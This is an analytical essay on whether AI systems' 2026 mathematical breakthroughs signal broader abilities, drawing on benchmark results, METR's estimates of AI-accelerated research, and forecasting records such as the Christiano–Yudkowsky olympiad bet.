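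Anthropic saw something similar when teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific work in two exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer restrictions for approved users. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "exhibits subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited loosely relevant papers and treated small variations on existing work as more original than they were.

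In persuasion, unlike mathematics, a speaker can't use a proof checker to find out which argument will work, and an argument that convinces one person may annoy another. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study appeared in June, before GPT-6 Astra, so it does not compare a single model's abilities in mathematics and persuasion. It does show that AI can surpass experts outside mathematics and programming.

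### Does success in mathematics extend to the sciences?

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) thinks the mathematical results have limited implications for other sciences. He compares mathematics to chess. Both have formal rules, so in his view they were always going to suit machines that apply rules step by step. But scientists have to do experiments, and they study things such as planets and societies that nobody can derive from axioms.

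The comparison with chess explains less than Frank suggests. EQP applied formal rules without error in 1996, yet no program of its kind came close to proving the Riemann hypothesis in the decades that followed. GPT-3, which did not work by formal rules, often failed at school arithmetic. If AI succeeded in mathematics only because the subject suits rule-following machines, the symbolic programs should have solved those problems first. The hard part was choosing among countless permitted steps, and scientists also have to choose among countless possibilities.

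Frank's stronger point is that AI cannot anticipate what new experiments will reveal. People often can't either, which is why they do experiments, so this does not separate human scientists from machines. But it does mean that a model cannot make discoveries about the physical world as fast as it proves theorems, because experiments take time.

The results in physics since Frank wrote are mostly on the mathematical side of the subject. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes two that involved GPT-6 Astra:

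- Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used it to work on defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of separate points instead of continuous space. Craig supplied a strategy and Astra did most of the detailed proof, with parts of it in Lean. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".
- Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, used it to propose a quantum theory of gravity. His 83-page paper derives a known formula for the entropy of black holes, among other things. Physicists are still disputing it.

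A proof checker could confirm that each calculation follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe our universe. These results therefore show that mathematical ability extends into theoretical physics, which is consistent with Frank's argument, but they do not test his claim about experiments.

Other results challenge Frank's view more strongly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These designs worked in the physical world, though engineers know the laws of electronics far better than biologists know the workings of a cell. Astra's Terminal-Bench Science score was also almost three times Sol's. In the biology exercise, however, the model was good at reviewing literature and doing computations but bad at judging what was new or important. That fits Frank's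 view that current AI lacks an understanding of context. He was right to expect difficulty there, but "limited" understates how much models already help with the computational part of science.

### Yudkowsky, Williams and AI research

Yudkowsky and Williams mostly address different questions about the Riemann proof, although they seem to disagree. Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind it will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams asks whether the ability it required extends far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers could apply the same training methods to law, chemistry and accounting one at a time and succeed in each, even if a gain in one never helped with another. Yudkowsky's prediction would then be right, and Williams's doubt would also be justified.

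OpenAI's separate training for professional work fits this combination. So do the experiments on smaller models, in which training on mathematics helped with programming and science but often did little for other tasks. The strong results on games and persuasion are evidence against the broadest version of Williams's suggestion, that models might be good at little besides mathematics and code. His narrower example, planning a wedding, is much closer to the ordinary work in which the models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard.

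Yudkowsky does not say when he expects models to become very good at every testable task, so their current scores of 41 percent on AutomationBench and 49 on FrontierCode 2.0 do not refute his prediction. The scores do show that the methods have not yet had that effect. The task that worries him most is making AI better at making AI. He compares the Riemann proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the process that made it might soon produce uranium that is.

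The most detailed evidence on this task comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

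A doubling in the pace of progress could require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which research needs labour *L* and computing power for experiments *K* in equal measure:

rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(*L* × *K*).

If *K* stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra thinks algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to account for METR's overall figure, because computing power also contributes to progress and has not sped up in the same way. She allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and squaring the rate adds to the uncertainty. If algorithms were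 improving only 1.4 times as fast, the formula would give about twice the labour.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also measured the effect of AI, in an experiment that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so it does not show how much faster either group worked than people without AI. Success on this task is also easy to check by timing the program.

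Choosing what to research has no such test. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 and described it as a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. So far, Yudkowsky's prediction holds for the parts of AI research that have a clear measure of success. How much this speeds up the whole field depends on how much the other parts slow it down, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

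### Aaronson's objection to moving milestones

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson focuses more on how sceptics respond to AI's achievements than on what models still cannot do. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a "neverending shell game" in which people promise to change their minds when AI achieves something dramatic, then name a new condition once it has. Writing in September, after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, he recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved such a problem.

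Results on ARC-AGI-3 support this complaint. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent, a sceptic could reasonably cite the score as proof that a model good at mathematics could not cope with anything unfamiliar. Astra has since scored 99.9 percent, so that argument no longer holds. Anyone who relied on it should now expect more from AI, even if other weaknesses remain.

But learning how a machine can reach a milestone is sometimes a good reason to drop that milestone, as when Wang's rigid procedure proved the Logic Theorist's theorems. Aaronson's objection applies to people who change the milestone without having learned anything new about how a machine can reach it.

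Aaronson also proposes asking whether the news of 2026 would have looked to someone in 2006 like the beginning of a rapid takeoff in AI, and he is surely right that it would. That person would rightly have found the mathematics astonishing. But they would probably also have expected a machine that solves Navier–Stokes to be better than people at nearly everything, because a person able to solve it could certainly learn routine office work. The models that Epoch AI tested contradict that assumption. Aaronson acknowledges the unevenness, noting that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

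### Is the dividing line mathematics or checkability?

There are two simple ways to explain why the models are so much better at some tasks than others. One is that they are good at mathematics and programming and worse at everything else. The other is that they are good at checkable tasks, whatever the subject. Most mathematics benchmarks cannot separate these explanations, because their tasks are both mathematical and checkable. The useful cases are those where the two come apart:

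| Task | Mathematics or programming? | Can someone reliably test the result? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing unfamiliar games | No | Yes | Close to a perfect score |
| Explaining a new proof briefly | Yes | No | A draft of more than 250,000 pages |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No | No | Worse than people |
| Persuading people | No | Only on average | Better than experts |

The first two rows suggest that success depends more on whether answers can be checked than on whether the task is mathematical. Astra mastered the games, which are not mathematics. Claude explained the Riemann proof, a mathematical task, so badly that Alpöge refused to publish the result. Decades earlier, AM had similar trouble judging which of its concepts mattered.

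A reliable test makes reinforcement learning easier, and it also helps the model while it is working. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 percent of the time, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of completing the whole task without any checks. If it can check each step and try once more when it fails, its chance rises to 99.75 percent on each step and about 95 percent on the whole task. A model proving a theorem in Lean can get such checks throughout, but a model organising an event may not discover a booking mistake until the day of the event.

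Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three, with models trained to reason at length improving two to three times as fast as others. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can verify answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up.

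The fourth measure, WeirdML, fits neither explanation. It consists of unusual machine learning problems that a model solves by writing programs. Both explanations predict acceleration, because the work is programming and a computer can score the results, but Epoch AI found none. It suggests that this is because a model has only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The study could also have missed a change, because its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. If Epoch AI's suggestion is right, a reliable test makes improvement possible, but developers still have to use it to train models for that kind of work.

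The cybersecurity scores also show why it is risky to compare raw scores across fields. Two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and a computer can check the result in both. Yet Astra scored 100 percent on one and 42 percent on the other, because some checkable tasks are harder than others. Comparisons with people on the same task are more informative, but where no objective test exists, the result depends on the judges. METR's researchers, for example, might have rejected most designs by human colleagues as well.

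Persuasion is the clearest exception to both explanations. It is not mathematics, and an attempt to persuade cannot be checked the way a proof can. If someone donates after a single conversation, researchers cannot tell whether the argument caused the donation, so they have to compare many conversations to measure the effect. However, language models train on vast amounts of argument, advertising and advice from the internet, and they can recall relevant facts faster than any canvasser. Those advantages may be enough to make a model persuasive without a precise test of each attempt. Models had these advantages before any of them won an olympiad medal, so a forecaster looking for signs of persuasive AI would have learned more from the training data than from mathematics.

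## How well did forecasters predict and interpret the mathematical milestones?

Forecasters can misjudge both when a mathematical milestone will come and what it implies about other abilities. Errors of timing are much easier to document, because a predicted date can be compared with the actual one. In 1957 Simon and Newell expected computers to produce an important new theorem decades before they did. Forecasters in the 2020s mostly expected milestones to come later than they did.

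### The 2021 forecasts for MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. These were their central forecasts for 2022, in percent:

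| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1 | About 68 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4 | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to almost double in a year, from 6.9 percent, but it rose sevenfold. They had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025, and even that forecast had seemed surprisingly optimistic to Steinhardt. They were also far too confident, since the results on both MATH and MMLU fell in the extreme tails of their probability distributions.

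Bad luck and poor software explain some of this. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3 on June 30, the day the forecasts came due, so the MATH forecast would have looked much better a day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 using software without that limit. The group gave only about a 25 percent chance that the best score in 2026 would exceed 50.3, which Minerva reached in 2022.

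Forecasts for mathematics improved quickly after this. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6 percent, close to the middle of his range and also within Hypermind's. He had also predicted most of the reasons for the improvement, although he forgot that larger models would train on more data.

By 2023, Hypermind's forecasters were predicting competition mathematics better than MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That year's MMLU result was again far outside their range. At one point their central forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already score about 74 percent.

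### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger exercise from 2022, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mainly about geopolitics. The participants last revised their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

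Some of the questions asked about AI in 2024 and 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how probable each group had considered the results that models went on to achieve, in percent:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
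| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1 | 43.5 |

One surprise at 2.3 percent proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster should see one about once in 43 such forecasts. But the superforecasters were surprised by four results. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. These figures greatly exaggerate the failure, because the results were not independent: faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Both groups probably underestimated how fast language models in general would improve. The olympiad result was the biggest surprise, but the superforecasters considered the MMLU result even less likely than the MATH result.

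The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and they overestimated by a factor of at least 32 how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

The superforecasters did poorly on MATH partly because they had missed relevant news. In the first stage of the tournament, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, although Minerva came within five points of that in the summer of 2022. They later raised their forecasts. The experts were probably more likely to have heard about Minerva, which may explain part of their lead on the AI questions. Across all 38 questions with known answers, most of them on other subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

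### Forecasts about the Millennium problems

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are both among the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium problems. Many forecasting questions about them depend on the prize rules as well as the mathematics.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. The median answers were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes a year later.

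The experts may still turn out to be right about 2027, even though this looks like another large error. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore cannot qualify before September 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he found this rule while checking the question's wording, and so put the chance of a qualifying solution by 2027 at 2 percent.

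Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the median of both the experts and the other superforecasters. He was unsure whether benchmark scores were relevant, because a Millennium problem requires intense thought over a very long time. With Moravec's paradox in mind, he also tried not to give too much weight to how hard the problems are for people. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company might solve a Millennium problem within a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis's timing was off by only a couple of months, although a rival company succeeded first.

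Other people with relevant knowledge were much more doubtful. LEAP quotes the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems.

Forecasters on public sites also expected a long wait, but some of the questions had very few participants. On Metaculus, forecasters predict when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal (*When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024). In August 2025 the median of 18 forecasters was August 2035. In June 2026, weeks after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. They may have thought the news unimportant, but more likely most of them had not returned to the question. In November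 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question (isinlor, 2020) gave a 38 percent chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved, whenever that happened, would be solved by AI.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Just before Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in about 2035. As recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters do not keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though he doubts it was anywhere near 2026.

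Mathematicians did not foresee the date of the proof either. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. After Anthropic announced a result about the zeta function in August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of one result, but little help in judging how soon a proof would come.

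The superforecasters in LEAP's thirteenth wave did better. According to Williams, they gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Events with a 10 percent chance happen fairly often, so this was a much smaller error than a median forecast of 2035. But their probability for the Riemann hypothesis must have been lower, because the question covered all the remaining problems.

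A very small prediction market also looks good in hindsight. In February 2026, the 16 traders in *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 20 percent chance to a proof by people and AI together, 3 percent to one by AI alone and 75 percent to no proof. But they were betting play money, and in a market that small, traders can move the price a long way without knowing much.

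AI models showed no special ability to predict their own progress. Mowshowitz describes a test in which the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, and Claude answered 0.05 percent. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

After the announcement, traders may have overcorrected. Within about a week, the market price for a solution to the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50. The problem, also on the Clay list, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one an overreaction.

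### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

None of these forecasts covers what a milestone would imply outside mathematics. Paul Christiano did estimate this in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in 2022, three years before AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent.

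The likelihood ratio follows from the odds before and after:

- before: 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3
- after: 0.40 / 0.60 = 2/3
- likelihood ratio: (2/3) / (1/3) = 2

Christiano therefore considered a medal twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 as if it would not. If he put the overall chance of a medal at 8 percent, his numbers imply a chance of 12.8 percent in the first case and 6.4 percent in the second. Because he already expected no medal, four years without one should have lowered his forecast for transformative AI by 2040 only slightly, from 25 percent to 23.7 percent.

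A ratio of 2 is modest for something he thought so unlikely. Even after that update, he would have considered transformative AI by 2040 less likely than not. A medal would have slightly more effect on his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes human ability very suddenly. That estimate would rise from 30 to 50 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, because he would have taken a medal as evidence that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the steady enlargement of models does.

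Christiano also listed questions on which the result would say little, and gave his reasons:

- **Deep facts about intelligence.** He and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods of proving theorems.
- **Whether to trust trends.** There was almost no trend in olympiad results to extrapolate.
- **Whether progress is smooth in crowded fields.** Few people had invested much in theorem proving, so a jump there would not be surprising.
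- **Whether investment will pour into important industries before AI becomes extremely powerful.** Theorem proving had little economic value.

He would not have changed his mind at all over a bronze or silver medal, which he considered much more likely than gold. By that rule, the silver-medal score in 2024 should not have changed his forecast for 2040.

#### The kind of system that won

The bet did not require the winning system to be a general-purpose model. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest argued that a program built for certain kinds of geometry, algebra and number theory might have scored 35 points at the 2015 olympiad while being far from able to solve the hard combinatorics problem.

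Christiano largely agreed that this kind of luck was possible. His firmest belief was that machines would struggle with the hardest problems. Among people, solving those problems correlates with winning gold, but he thought the correlation was much weaker for machines, and he had raised his probability of a gold medal for that reason.

His ratio of 2 therefore has to cover quite different ways of winning. The 2025 winners were general-purpose language models, which is a reason to raise the ratio, but that year's problems were unusually easy, which is a reason to lower it. The two adjustments may roughly cancel.

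#### What the outcome said about the two forecasters

Yudkowsky won the bet. Commenters were unsure at first whether OpenAI's result met the terms, but the prediction market on the question eventually resolved in favor of a gold medal, and Christiano confirmed it.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, and Christiano valued this at one bit of "epistemic credit". Taken literally, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano would have gained much less if no AI had won gold, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent, a ratio of only about 1.1. A commenter objected that a doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested about 5 percent instead. Christiano basically agreed, and moved the recommendation to a footnote.

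By the time the bet ended, few people could connect it with the larger argument about how AI would develop. One reader said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". In the discussion, Christiano conceded but gave no new estimate for 2040, so it is unclear whether he made the change he had planned.

### How others interpreted the medals

Participants in LEAP's second wave explained their forecasts weeks after the 2025 medals. Those who gave high odds to a Millennium problem often cited the medals as a sign that mathematical ability would keep growing. Those who gave low odds tended to call research a different kind of challenge. A mathematician among them wrote that olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while Millennium problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Several also noted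 that models solved less than 10 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4.

The 2026 results on Tier 4 and two Millennium problems confirmed that the optimists were right about research mathematics. The doubters correctly described how research differs from a contest, but overestimated how long the difference would hold models back. These outcomes only partly test the inference from medals, since many of the optimists also relied on Hassabis's remark.

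After the medals, most experts still did not think general ability was near. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when experts and superforecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AI to outperform a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Most experts thought this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

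The same survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10 and compares AI with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average answers of people who took part both times:

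| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

All three groups moved upwards, but not far. Mathematics may have contributed little to the shift, because models also became much better at software over those months. The survey is also a poor guide to how people interpreted the research results of 2026, because it closed nine days before OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

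In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political events. He suspected they were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdraws that objection on the grounds that models can now solve important open problems in mathematics.

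Forecasting politics is a good test of breadth because it has no proof checker and the answer may take months to arrive. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI matched or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions by November 2026. De Neufville did not have to rely on mathematics to predict this, because AI systems already held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament when he wrote, and he had worked with a company that builds them. Most of the leading systems also had software designed specially for forecasting, although Alexander puts ordinary models such as Claude only about six months behind.

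### Has anyone scored the inference to general ability?

A milestone is a fairer test if people say beforehand what it would mean, because they cannot then adjust the meaning to suit the result. Yudkowsky says people had named the Riemann hypothesis as such a milestone for three decades. Williams's best-known example is weaker evidence for this. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. He was illustrating the danger of giving a very powerful machine an innocent goal. He assumed the machine was superintelligent and needed a hard problem to give it, which is different from claiming that only such a machine could find the proof.

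Christiano's statement about olympiad gold is much more useful, because it names the event, the conclusion and the size of the change. Even so, nobody can score it before transformative AI arrives or 2040 ends. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better:

| Forecast for 2040 | Score if transformative AI arrives | Score if it does not |
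|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 40 percent | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If it arrives, moving to 40 percent will have improved his score. But someone who had said 40 percent all along, for reasons unrelated to mathematics, would get the same score, so one outcome cannot show that a likelihood ratio of 2 was right for a medal. Showing that would require many milestones, with a record of how much each one changed people's forecasts and what happened afterward.

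The people who predicted the milestones best may not be the ones who understand them best. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

Forecasters could get an answer sooner by predicting an outcome earlier than 2040. Before an olympiad, for example, they could have predicted the best score on a test of office work a year later, both if a language model won gold and if none did. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Nobody seems to have scored a set of such forecasts for mathematical milestones and general ability.

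A related study by the Forecasting Research Institute gives an idea of how much evidence it would take to resolve some disagreements about AI. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and they looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The concerned group put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent, a difference in odds of a factor of about 208. Moving a sceptic to the concerned group's view would take about eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the weight Christiano gave to an olympiad gold medal as evidence about transformative AI.
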